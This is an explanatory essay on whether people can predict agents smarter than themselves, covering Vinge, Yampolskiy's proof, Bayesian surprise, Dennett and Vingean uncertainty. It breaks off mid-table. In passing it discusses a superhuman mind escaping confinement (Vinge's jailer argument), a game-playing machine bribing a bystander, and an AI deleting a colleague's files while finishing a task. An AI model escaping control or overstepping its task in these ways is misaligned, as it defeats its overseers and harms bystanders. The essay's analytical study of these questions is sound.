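# Can we predict agents smarter than ourselves? Computational irreducibility, predictable outcomes and AI alignment

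## What it means to predict an agent, and Vinge's claim about the limit

Whether people can predict agents more intelligent than themselves is an old question about artificial intelligence, with roots in mathematics and science fiction. An agent here is a system that chooses actions to bring about some results rather than others, such as a person, a company or a chess program. Some writers hold that nobody can foresee what an agent smarter than every human will do. Others answer that we already make such predictions. For example, an amateur playing a strong chess program can't predict its next move but knows the program will win.

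The dispute matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers or people in general want. If we can know nothing in advance about a superhuman system, nobody can establish that it is safe before switching it on. But we may still be able to check a good deal about it if only its individual moves are unpredictable, so it matters what exactly we are trying to predict.

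### Five targets of prediction

A game of chess offers at least five things to predict.

| Target | Example |
|---|---|
| The next action | The program will answer with knight to f6 |
| The whole sequence of actions | A list of every move the program will play until the game ends |
| The probabilities of different actions | Knight to f6 60%, pawn to d5 30%, anything else 10% |
| The outcome | The program will win |
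| A property of everything the program does | The program will never make an illegal move |

An action is a single choice. An outcome is the state of the world the actions lead to, and a property is a yes-or-no fact about everything the system does.

A sequence of actions is far harder to predict than a single action. Someone who predicts the program's move correctly half the time has about a one in a trillion chance of predicting forty in a row, if the guesses are independent. Outcomes are easier to predict than sequences, because an enormous number of different games end in the same result. For the same reason, someone who knows only that the program will win can't work out the moves, although a full list of both sides' moves would be enough to work out the result.

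A probability forecast can be accurate and still give almost no information. Suppose the program has thirty legal moves and a beginner gives each of them one chance in thirty. Statisticians would call the beginner calibrated, because exactly one of the thirty moves gets played. A grandmaster who gives one move a 60% chance, and is right six times in ten, is also calibrated but knows much more about what the program will do. Calling an agent "unpredictable" rules out certainty, but it doesn't tell us how much better than a blind guess a forecast can be.

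A claim about an agent's properties covers situations that nobody has seen yet, so a single exception refutes it. Some properties are still easy to establish. Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on mathematics and AI alignment, calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" when an observer cannot imagine all of its options. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* explains that the best chess programs are uncontainable on the board for a novice, who still knows that they will not reach out and upset the board. The novice can be confident of this without understanding chess, because the programs have no arms.

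Someone who can reliably predict an outcome may still be unable to predict properties of the behavior that leads to it. An amateur who is sure of losing to a chess program cannot say whether the program will sacrifice its queen. Similarly, someone who is sure that an AI system will finish its assigned task may have no idea whether it will delete a colleague's files in the process.

Forecasting the outcome requires knowing the agent's goal and its capability. A goal is a result the agent chooses its actions to reach, and a terminal goal is one it pursues for its own sake. The chess program's terminal goal is checkmate, and it captures pieces only as a means to that. Capability is how reliably the agent reaches its goals across different circumstances and opponents. Neither is enough alone, because a beginner also aims at checkmate but lacks the skill to reach it reliably, and a grandmaster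 bribed to lose is highly capable but will lose. The amateur's confidence therefore depends on knowing what the programmers built the program to do, which is easy to know for a chess program.

None of this requires us to decide whether a program "really" has goals or intelligence. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* considers a philosophy student who denies that a "merely deterministic" machine can think, and replies that if the machine is building a Dyson sphere (a vast structure around a star to collect its energy), we can settle the definition later.

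### Why a deterministic system can be unpredictable

The student is right that a chess program can be deterministic. Unless its programmers added random choices, it plays the same move every time it is given the same position and settings. But that does not make it predictable to every observer, because predictability also depends on how much information, time and computing power the observer has.

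The ten-billionth decimal digit of pi is fixed, but a person without a computer can do no better than give each of the ten digits a one-in-ten chance. Logical uncertainty is this kind of uncertainty about what follows from facts you already have, because you lack the time or computing power to work it out. An observer who has a chess program's complete code faces the same kind of uncertainty about its moves.

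A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected that we could predict the exact moves of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, by working through all its calculations on paper. In principle we could, but it would take too long. If a program examines a hundred million positions a second, a clerk who examines one a second without sleeping needs more than three years to reproduce one second of its work, and about 570 years to reproduce a move on which it spends three minutes. The answer would be correct but too late to be useful, and the clerk would have found it by running the program on slower hardware. A faster computer could use the same method to give the move in advance, but few observers of the most powerful systems can count on having a computer faster than the system itself. Stephen Wolfram's claim of computational irreducibility, which he drew from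 experiments with simple programs, is that for at least some processes every method of prediction must do roughly as much work as running the process.

Random events can also add up to a predictable total. Nobody can predict the next spin of a fair roulette wheel, but the casino's owner can forecast the year's takings quite closely.

### From Good's machine to Vinge's wall

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good gave the best-known definition of a machine more intelligent than any person. In a passage that Vinge (1993) quotes at length in *Technological Singularity*, he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one, and so on, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called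 it the last invention that people need ever make, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good worried about controlling an ultraintelligent machine. By his definition, such a machine would predict us better than we predict one another, because predicting others is an intellectual activity. The definition leaves open whether we could predict the machine, a question that the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge pressed.

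Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and novelist, ran into the problem while writing fiction. His story "Bookworm, Run!", published in the magazine *Analog* in 1966, follows a chimpanzee whom surgeons have raised to human intelligence and linked by radio to an enormous database. Vinge thought the important sequel would be about the first human to receive such an amplification. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, turned the idea down, replying, "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge could write the chimpanzee's thoughts because the surgeons had only raised it to the intelligence of its author and readers.

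In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, Vinge recalled first using the word "singularity" later, on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference in 1982. Vinge's example there was that if Mark Twain were brought to the present in a time machine, you could explain our world to him in a day or two, but you could not explain it to a goldfish. Past inventions had consequences that nobody expected but anyone could understand afterwards, whereas minds greater than ours would produce a world we could no more understand than a goldfish can understand ours. The name comes from the physics of black holes, from which an outside observer can obtain only a few kinds of information.

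Vinge set the idea out in full in an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. The essay names four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, and Vinge (2010) stood by both dates. He also wrote that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to extrapolate carefully from known science, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but now their most diligent extrapolations reached it soon.

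Vinge also distinguishes two kinds of superior mind. *Weak superhumanity* is a human-like mind that runs faster. *Strong superhumanity* is a better kind of mind, though he admits that it is hard to say precisely what that would be. He asks whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, however fast it ran, would add up to one human insight. An observer who fell behind a mind that was only faster could catch up by studying the record of its thoughts for long enough. If strong superhumanity exists, extra time would not help the observer understand it, just as extra time does not help the dog.

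### Two claims, one stronger than the other

Vinge makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a writer cannot portray a mind greater than their own. The second is that nobody living before such minds exist can know what will happen once they do.

The claim about portrayal concerns actions. An author writing a brilliant general has to supply the general's plan move by move, so the general can plan no better than the author. Arbital calls the rule that characters cannot be smarter than their author Vinge's Law, and distinguishes it from Vinge's Principle, the corresponding claim about predicting real agents. The rule is less of a limit on portraying a mind that is only faster, because an author can spend a week on a reply that the character gives in a second. Novelists have mostly avoided having to portray minds that are smarter in other ways. Vinge invented a galaxy in which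 superhuman intelligence is impossible in certain regions, and set the stories there. Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* follows events from the 2010s to the 2070s, and according to Vinge, Stross no longer seriously claimed by the end of it to be describing what a world with superhuman intelligence would be like.

The claim about history concerns outcomes, and it does not follow from the claim about portrayal. A novelist who cannot write the winning plan can still write that the machine won. Vinge does much the same in the 1993 essay when he argues against the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that people could confine superhuman devices and examine their results safely. Vinge asks you to imagine being locked in your house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than you do, so that a year of your thought takes about half a minute of their time. Over some years of your own time,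 you would surely find a way out. Vinge does not say how, but he confidently predicts the outcome for the sort of mind that is supposed to be behind the wall.

### Replies from Bostrom and Nielsen

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people, including Good, to comment on the idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, though Good did not, and Vinge replied to them. Several of the commentators directly challenged his claim of unknowability.

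The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that talk of a singularity mixes three claims: that progress will become extremely fast, that superintelligence will arrive, and that nobody can predict what comes after. Someone can accept the first two and reject the third, as Bostrom was inclined to do. The third means that we can know nothing about the world after the singularity. We would then have no reason to try to make the event go well, because we could not tell which of our present actions would help.

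Bostrom then predicted that a superintelligence would probably spread into space in an expanding sphere, at a good fraction of the speed of light. If many independent agents competed with each other, economic reasoning would predict parts of their behaviour. His most ambitious prediction was that the values of a superintelligence's builders would largely determine where the world ended up, because people would have built it and it would have great power to make the world fit whatever it valued. Bostrom pictured a small number of "tracks", each leading to the state that contains as much as possible of one value. This forecast would be useful even though we might be unable to compute what that state looked like in physical detail, or to imagine living in it.

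This is the chess argument on a cosmic scale. The agent's goal and capability together determine the result, so the prediction again depends on knowing the goal. Bostrom assumed that the builders would make no serious mistake in giving the machine its values and that it would keep its most basic ones. If they do make a mistake, the machine's values still determine the outcome, but the observer no longer knows what they are. The goal could be to fill the universe with park benches, to use Bostrom's example. Our ignorance of the goal would then be the obstacle to prediction, as it can be with a rather stupid agent whose goal is hidden.

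The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". On this view, predicting something only requires giving different futures different probabilities. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody was certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. The future after superhuman AI would be wholly unpredictable only if we couldn't rule out any possibility, or even judge one less likely than another.

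Physics rules out many things an agent might do. Faster-than-light signals would allow messages into the past, which gives us strong reason to think that no machine will ever send them. In 1982 two groups of researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. Computer science also sets limits. In the problem called Succinct Circuit Value, the task is to find the output of a huge logical circuit from a short description of it, and theorists have proved that no ordinary computer can do this efficiently in every case. These are predictions of properties, and they hold for an agent of any intelligence, but they are far from what most people would want to know. Nielsen acknowledged this, and was unsure whether we could say anything useful about social, political and economic institutions in a world with agents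 smarter than us. The limits show that we can predict some things about such agents, but not whether we can predict what will happen to us.

In the answers, Vinge conceded to Nielsen that even superhuman minds could not reach some clear goals. Vinge had earlier suggested that any goal humans could state and objectively measure would be attainable after the singularity, which was itself a sweeping prediction of outcomes. Hanson had objected to the goldfish comparison on the grounds that a goldfish fails to understand us because it has no abstract thought, whereas people do and so could understand a higher mind at least in general terms. Vinge admitted to having no "killer argument" against this, and had come to find it more plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman would be much like a human, with extraordinarily good intuition supplied from below. Vinge still thought it "very credible"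 that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from past progress and less knowable. This was a milder claim, and in 1998 Vinge's intuition still favoured the strong version. Vinge's (2005) notes for a later talk also make the comparative claim, describing what comes after as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" than earlier technological advances.

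## The argument that predicting a smarter agent requires equal intelligence

The standard argument that you cannot predict an agent smarter than yourself uses the chess computer Deep Blue. If you could predict its every move, from any position and without a computer's help, you could have played those moves against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 and done as well as Deep Blue did. You can't play chess that well, so you can't predict every move. Arbital limits the general claim, Vinge's Principle, to domains too complicated for perfect play, where a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes the same argument about Stockfish 17, a modern chess program.

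The argument is that anyone who can predict an expert's choices can play as well as the expert by copying them, so how well you can play limits how well you can predict. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, when IBM's programmers built a chess program that played better than they did, they necessarily gave up the ability to foresee its moves by intuition.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned the principle into a claim about every superintelligent system. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, called an intelligent system unpredictable if people cannot foresee its specific actions "precisely and consistently", even when they know its terminal goals. On this definition, someone who knows what the system is after but not how it will get there has not predicted it, and neither has someone whose forecasts are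 vague or only sometimes right. Yampolskiy then argued by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
5. Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the supposition in line 1 is false.

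The paper also mentions Rice's theorem, a result about what programs can determine about other programs, and Wolfram's computational irreducibility, but the proof uses neither. It relies only on the definition of superintelligence and on the inferences that anyone who can predict an agent's decisions can make the same decisions, and that anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the agent.

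### Every decision, or most of them?

The proof rules out only perfect prediction, because the contradiction arises only if the person in line 1 is right every time. Someone who correctly predicts 99 in 100 of a chess program's moves could copy a forty-move game without error about two times in three, if the errors are independent. In the other games they would play at least one move the program would not have chosen, and that move might lose the game. They would be a very strong player but still weaker than the program, which is consistent with line 4.

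The imitation argument still has some force when predictions are less than 100% accurate. A person who correctly predicted 99 of every 100 moves by a chess program would probably play better than any grandmaster, and no unaided person plays that well. The accuracy the argument allows depends on which moves the person predicts correctly. Many moves are easy to predict, such as the only legal reply to a check. A novice could predict all of those and still lose every game because of mistakes on the few moves that require the program's skill.

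Yampolskiy accepted that people could predict a superintelligence better than chance. The journal version of the argument, *Unpredictability of AI: On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent* (2020), correctly limits the result to predicting all of the agent's actions. Yampolskiy also co-wrote the best-known published criticism, *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021). This survey of theorems about what AI or its makers cannot do marks the result as proved but not rigorously, with the query "definition of superhuman?" beside it. It adds that the proof does not exclude imperfect predictions that are precise enough to be useful, and leaves open how much predictability would be sufficient.

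For safety, people often need to know only whether an agent's next action will be harmful. A correct forecast that the action will be harmless does not tell the forecaster which action to copy, so the imitation argument does not apply. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calls an agent *strongly predictable* in a new situation if an observer can work out the one decision it will make, and *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision. Weak predictability is enough to guarantee safety if the observer can rule out all the unsafe decisions.

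However, an agent may fail to be even weakly predictable for reasons unrelated to its intelligence. Bellot and colleagues imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how each one affects the patients in its training data. Its developers, who have the same data, want to use it for patients who also take a second drug that controls their blood pressure. Two accounts of how the treatments work fit the data exactly. On one account, the first treatment would succeed for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. On the other, the first would succeed for 80% and the second for 40%. The AI will choose the treatment that would succeed more often on its own account, and nobody can tell from the data which account that is.

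The difficulty arises because the second drug produces combinations of patient and blood pressure that never occurred in training. If these combinations had been common in the data, the developers would have had a better chance of ruling something out. Even a developer of unlimited intelligence would face the same difficulty, because the data do not contain the answer.

### Slow predictors, copies and known weaknesses

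Line 2 requires the predictor to finish in time. The clerk who works through Deep Blue's calculations on paper can name every move, but too slowly to play them in a tournament. The reader who raised that case on Arbital's page concluded that if we define intelligence so that Deep Blue has more of it than we do, the principle holds only under time limits.

Someone with a copy of the program and a fast enough computer satisfies line 2, because they can run the copy in advance and play its moves. This time the step to line 3 fails, since owning a copy of Deep Blue doesn't make a person as smart as Deep Blue. The person and the copy together may be as capable as the original, but line 4 compares the superintelligence with persons alone. Arbital's version of the principle avoids this problem because it covers only prediction "without machine aid". Developers of AI systems have machine aid, including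 the system's own code, so the proof does not establish what they can predict. It also doesn't cover a second AI that is as capable as the first and is used to predict it.

Line 3 also depends on what "smart" means. If intelligence is the ability to act well across many situations, a person who can always make the same decisions as a superintelligence is as intelligent as it is. If intelligence is the ability to work out good decisions, it also matters how the person found them, because copying a neighbour's exam answers does not make a student as clever as the neighbour. Yampolskiy did not choose between these definitions.

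Line 4 doesn't rule out known weaknesses, because an agent can be smarter than any person overall and still make mistakes that people can foresee. Suppose a strong chess program always captures a pawn offered in a certain way, even when the capture loses. An amateur who has noticed this can predict the capture without being able to play the rest of the game as well as the program does. Arbital calls an agent "efficient" if it never makes a mistake you can predict, which is a stronger condition than being smarter than you. Arbital also defines a superintelligence more strictly than Yampolskiy does, as a system that outperforms all humans on every cognitive problem. Using that definition would fix most of this problem, but the proof would then cover fewer systems.

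### A version based on world models

Yampolskiy repeated the proof word for word in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). A later article, *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, describes the earlier arguments for unpredictability as "brief and rather informal" and tries to make the proof more rigorous. It assumes that an agent can act well in a complex environment only if it has a good model of that environment, meaning an internal way to predict what will happen and what its actions will lead to. Smarter agents therefore have better models. To predict agent A, an observer B has to anticipate choices that depend on A's model. If B is less intelligent, its model is worse, and the article concludes that a worse model cannot accurately predict a better one.

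The main claim in this version is that prediction gets harder with each increase in intelligence and becomes impossible at some point. The argument does not require a threshold called superintelligence.

The impossibility claim does not follow, because B's model can be worse than A's overall and still be accurate about A. A patient who knows little medicine can predict that the doctor will prescribe the same tablets as last year. The argument is sound for choices that depend on knowledge B lacks, such as a prescription the patient would need more medical knowledge to predict.

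The article also considers the objection that a less intelligent observer might compensate by using a simpler or faster model. It replies that smarter agents have usually been under more pressure to make their models compact and fast, and that artificial neural networks are already much faster than people. It still allows that an exception is "conceivable", though implausible in practice. A proof by contradiction cannot allow exceptions, so this is an argument about which agents are likely to exist.

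### Noughts and crosses, and players of equal skill

Arbital and the critics of its principle both exclude games in which people already know the best play. Anyone who knows the basic strategies of noughts and crosses can draw against a perfect opponent, so no machine can be superhuman at it, and line 4 is false within the game. Arbital adds that the exception holds only while the game is closed. A machine would have options outside the nine squares if it could turn its circuits into a radio transmitter, get onto the Internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

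Even in a closed game of noughts and crosses, though, you might be unable to predict the machine's moves. All nine opening squares lead to a draw if both sides then play perfectly, so a perfect player could start anywhere. Although perfect unaided prediction would make you at least as good as the agent, you can be as good as the agent without being able to predict it.

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Dean Foster and Peyton Young concluded that in some situations perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other by observing each other's actions, although neither is smarter than the other. In the games they studied, as Brcic and Yampolskiy describe them, each player is unsure what the opponent stands to gain. A player who forms a prediction acts on it, and the opponent sees the action and may change course, making the prediction wrong.

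### Options that nobody thought of

In chess, even a novice can list the program's legal moves. Outside games, an observer may not know what an agent's options are, which Arbital calls cognitive uncontainability. An agent is *strongly* uncontainable if it can use facts we don't know to find strategies that we would not recognise as successful even if we saw them in advance. Arbital's example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They would understand a plan to bring cold water from the river, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they would not know the physics that makes it work.

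How far an agent can go beyond the solutions we can imagine depends on whether the domain is "rich", by which Arbital means that extra computing power keeps leading to better solutions. Noughts and crosses is not rich, because anyone can explore it completely. A problem with one excellent solution among countless useless ones, and no clues for finding it, is not rich either. A superintelligence might do no better on it than we would.

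Yampolskiy quotes arguments on both sides about how rich the real world is. Human psychology seems to be a rich domain, since it is complicated and people have often been surprised by newly found ways to exploit it. People in the tenth century could not have set limits on what the twentieth would do, and we have little reason to think we are the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. But we know some domains very well, and chemists can be confident that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reactions.

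A system can also surprise us without being smart, so failing to predict it doesn't show that it is smarter than we are. According to Arbital, a program might find strategies nobody expected by searching possibilities that people find hard to handle, while being less competent than a person overall. In Arbital's view, most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. A random number generator is harder to predict than any chess program, and it has no competence at all.

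### Measuring surprise

Yampolskiy proposed to measure the amount of unpredictability with *Bayesian surprise*, a quantity introduced by Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi, who used it to study attention. The description in *Novelty or Surprise?* starts with an observer who gives probabilities to several hypotheses M. The observer sees some data D and revises the probabilities by Bayes' theorem. Bayesian surprise is the divergence between the beliefs after the observation and the beliefs before it:

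surprise = Σ P(M|D) × log₂ [ P(M|D) / P(M) ]

Here P(M) is the probability of a hypothesis before the observation, P(M|D) is its probability afterwards, and the sum runs over all hypotheses. Itti and Baldi called the unit a "wow". For a single hypothesis, one wow is a doubling of its probability.

Suppose you play an unfamiliar chess program and think it equally likely to be strong or weak. It sacrifices a knight. You think a strong program would do this in 8% of such positions and a weak one in 2%. The sacrifice is four times as likely from a strong program, so you now think the program is strong with probability 80%. The surprise is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), or about 0.28 wows. *Human Perception of Surprise* (2018) notes that some researchers measure the divergence between the old and new beliefs in the opposite direction. That would give 0.32 here.

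*Shannon surprise*, also called surprisal, depends only on how improbable the event was. Before the sacrifice, you gave it a probability of 5%, the average of 8% and 2%, so its Shannon surprise is log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits. If you had given both a strong and a weak program a 5% chance of sacrificing the knight, the Shannon surprise would be the same, but the Bayesian surprise would be zero, because you would have learned nothing from the move about which kind of program you faced.

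Itti and Baldi illustrated the difference with a television screen full of static, an example that *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* retells. Each pattern of random dots is extremely improbable, so every frame has a very high Shannon surprise. The viewer is surprised when the static first appears, but soon stops learning from it and loses interest.

Bayesian surprise is therefore a poor match for Yampolskiy's definition, because it measures how much an observer learns rather than whether the observer failed to name the next action. A roulette wheel you know to be fair is as unpredictable as a wheel can be, yet no spin changes your beliefs about it. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 mathematical definitions and sorts them into four categories. Yampolskiy's definition needs the category called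 "prediction surprise", the mismatch between a prediction and an observation. The size of the change in belief falls under a separate category, "information gain surprise".

Bayesian surprise also fades with experience. If the chess program makes a second move that is four times as likely from a strong program, your confidence rises from 80% to 94%, and the surprise is only 0.12 wows. After a hundred games, the surprise would be close to zero, although you might be no better at naming the next move. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) describes the same weakness in scientific work, where a lot of earlier data can make an observer so "stubborn" that a rare and important anomaly causes little surprise. One remedy, called confidence-corrected surprise, compares the observer's beliefs with those of a learner who starts with no opinion.

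### Does surprise grow with the gap in intelligence?

Yampolskiy also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that the amount of surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. The paper offers no data to support this. If surprise means Bayesian surprise, an observer who already knows how strong the agent is may learn almost nothing from its moves, however large the gap.

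Shannon surprise is not much better. A beginner who gives each of thirty legal moves the same probability gets log₂ 30, or about 4.9, bits of surprise from any move, whether the opponent is a club player or Stockfish. The rule is more plausible for different observers of the same agent, since a grandmaster should usually predict a strong program's moves better than a beginner does. But the size of that advantage depends on the game and on how well each observer knows the program.

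A thought experiment on Arbital separates surprise from intelligence. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down a probability for every legal move. A second player, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random using the probabilities you wrote down for Deep Blue in the same position. You therefore expect both players' moves to surprise you equally, even though Deep Blue is a world-class player and RandomBlue is only sampling from your guesses.

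You would also react differently to an unlikely move from each player. Deep Blue chooses the move it rates highest, so if it passes over the move you thought best, it has probably found a better one that you missed, and you should expect the game to go worse for you than you did before. RandomBlue's unlikely move was chosen at random, and you had good reason to think it was bad, so you should expect to win sooner.

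## The reply that outcomes can be predicted when actions cannot

Deep Blue and RandomBlue surprise you equally often, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. You must therefore know something about Deep Blue that your list of likely moves leaves out, namely what its moves are meant to achieve. Several writers have built on this point to answer the claim that smarter agents are unpredictable. They argue that we can often predict the outcome of an agent's choices without predicting the choices themselves.

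### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) distinguished three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the *physical stance*, you work out from the laws of physics what every part of the machine will do. From the *design stance*, you assume that the machine works as its makers intended and follow the steps of its program. From the *intentional stance*, you treat the machine as a rational agent with knowledge and goals, and predict that it will choose the move that best serves those goals given what it knows. The best chess programs were already too complicated for even their designers to follow step by step, so an opponent's best hope was the intentional stance. Dennett wrote that people were free to refuse to describe a computer this way, but that they would then lose to it.

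Dennett used the stance to predict moves, where the imitation argument is strongest. He saw that a forecast may fail because the predictor is wrong about what the computer knows or wants, because several moves are equally good, or because the predictor is worse than the computer at finding the best move. The last case is Vinge's Principle, which Dennett stated more than twenty years before Vinge's essay.

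Ten years later, Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, put more emphasis on how the intentional stance can narrow the possibilities when it cannot pick out a single action. In a typical chess position, perhaps six of the legal moves are worth considering. If there are thirty legal moves, identifying those six improves a blind guess from one chance in thirty to about one in six. Similarly, nobody can predict a stock trader's exact purchases, but someone who knows the trader's views may be confident that he will not buy shares in utilities today.

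Dennett counted this lack of detail as a strength, because it allows long chains of prediction. Suppose the US Secretary of State announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB. Nothing like it has ever happened, yet we can predict that the President would meet the Cabinet, the Secretary would lose his duties during an investigation, reporters would write stories, and readers would write letters to the editor. No practical extension of physics could give us those predictions.

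He also imagined a contest between an ordinary person and a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle on Earth. They overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone with someone who is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner. She asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine. The person predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after calculating many other events, including that the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away and so avoid a collision. To a Martian who knew nothing of beliefs and desires, the person's success would look like magic. The person does not need to predict what happens on the road, because the driver will deal with it.

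### From Kasparov to Stockfish

In *Belief in Intelligence* (October 2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, asked what it means for a weak chess player to believe that Garry Kasparov is better than a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". The weak player cannot tell the two apart by their moves. He can only guess at the best move, so he predicts the same next move for both. But he still expects a game between them to end, probably, in one of the positions that count as a win for Kasparov. The more probability he puts on that set of positions, the better he thinks Kasparov is.

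Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives you to the airport in a city you don't know. At each intersection you can't tell whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight, and over twenty intersections there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences. You are still so sure of reaching the airport that you have planned your day around it.

We usually make long-range predictions in one of two other ways. Astronomers start from the present positions of the planets and calculate forward step by step. For simpler processes, a formula can skip the steps. If a coin shows heads now and turns over once a minute, it will show heads in a hundred minutes. The same formula also gives the coin's state at minute 37. Your model of the drive doesn't predict anything about the halfway point, and you can use it without knowing where the journey starts.

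Readers of the post doubted that this was remarkable. One pointed out that we can't calculate a pinball's path around the bumpers either, but we know it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another replied that if you know how likely the ball is to bounce left or right at each point, you can work out from those chances alone that it will reach the bottom, but you can't work out from the chances of Kasparov's various moves that he will win, unless you also know that he is trying to.

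A third reader compared Kasparov to a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can say when it will switch the heating on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room, but anyone can predict the temperature. The temperature stays the same because the thermostat adjusts the heating to keep it there, switching it on more often in colder weather. This seems to explain why such forecasts work, and it means that predictable outcomes are not special to superhuman minds. Yudkowsky's term "optimization process" also covers natural selection. However, the thermostat's switching is hard to predict because we don't know the weather, while Kasparov's moves are hard to predict even though we can see the whole board.

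Arbital's term for this is *Vingean uncertainty*, which means being unsure which actions a capable agent will take while being fairly sure of the outcome. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the reply in 2025 on the website If Anyone Builds It, using Stockfish as the example, and extended it to AIs that act in the world. They argue that the smarter such an AI is, the harder it is to predict exactly what it will do, and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve whatever goal it is pursuing.

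### A prize behind one of ten doors

We can sometimes be certain of an action's result without knowing what the action will be. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors, and we don't know which. If an agent wants the prize and can see through the doors, we can't predict which door it will open, but we can predict that it will find the prize. If a machine opens a door at random instead, we can't predict either.

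From our point of view, the agent is equally likely to open any of the ten doors, because the prize is equally likely to be behind any of them. The machine is also equally likely to open any of them. But the agent always finds the prize, while the machine finds it one time in ten.

| | Agent that sees the prize | Random chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it opens door 7 | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that it finds the prize | 100% | 10% |
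| If it opens door 7, chance that the prize is there | 100% | 10% |

The chance of finding the prize is the sum, over the ten doors, of the chance that the prize is behind that door *and* the chooser opens it. For the agent, each door contributes 10% × 100%, for a total of 100%. For the random chooser, each contributes 10% × 10%, for a total of 10%. A list of how likely each door is to be opened doesn't show that the agent's choice depends on where the prize is, while the random chooser's does not. Because the agent's choice depends on this, once it walks up to door 7 we know the prize is there, although we didn't a moment before.

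The RandomBlue thought experiment works in the same way. Suppose a clue leads us to think that the prize is behind door 1 with probability 55% and behind each of the other nine doors with probability 5%. We build a mimic that picks a door at random with those probabilities. We expect both the seeing agent and the mimic to open door 1 with probability 55%, but the agent always finds the prize, while the mimic finds it with probability 0.55² + 9 × 0.05², or 32.5%.

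Suppose that each of them opens door 7, which we thought unlikely. If the agent opens it, we conclude that our clue misled us, and we remain certain that the agent has found the prize. If the mimic opens it, its chance of success falls from 32.5% to 5%. The mimic also does worse than we would, because we would open door 1 every time and win 55% of the time, while it often opens another door. For the same reason, even a poor chess player should expect to beat a RandomBlue built from his own guesses.

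Arbital argues that an unexpected move from Deep Blue is bad news for its opponent, because the program plays the move it rates highest. Say you thought that its best move would give it a 60% chance of winning, and that a certain odd-looking pawn push would give it 20%. If it pushes the pawn, it rated the push above every other move. Your 20% could be right only if you had overrated every other decent move on the board. It is much more likely that you misjudged only the pawn push, and that Deep Blue's real chance of winning is now above 60%. If RandomBlue pushes the pawn, you have no reason to change your estimate of 20%.

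### What the observer does not know

In chess, both players see every piece and know all the rules, and the position and the rules determine which moves win. A philosopher of science might therefore ask how anyone's beliefs about the result can differ from what their beliefs about the moves imply, since the moves determine the result.

If Anyone Builds It answers that the rules of chess determine a vast structure of possible games, most of which neither you nor Stockfish can ever examine. That structure determines which moves win, and your logical uncertainty about it plays the same role as the closed doors. A stronger player knows more about which moves win than you do. When it makes a move you didn't expect, you learn something about the consequences of rules you already knew, just as you learned where the prize was from the agent's choice of door.

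An observer with unlimited computing power, given the position and the program's code, would know both the moves and the result, and could not be surer of one than of the other. Vingean uncertainty is therefore possible only for someone with limited knowledge or limited time to think, which describes every actual observer. Stockfish is similarly unable to predict which move it will play ten turns from now, because that depends on your replies and on calculations it has yet to make.

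### What the forecast depends on

Yudkowsky named three things you must believe about a friend driving you to the airport before you can predict that you will arrive: he wants you to catch your flight, he can plan well enough to get you there, and he knows the city. The last two are both parts of capability. You also assume that the airport can be reached and that your friend is steering the car.

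| What you need to know | In the drive to the airport | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
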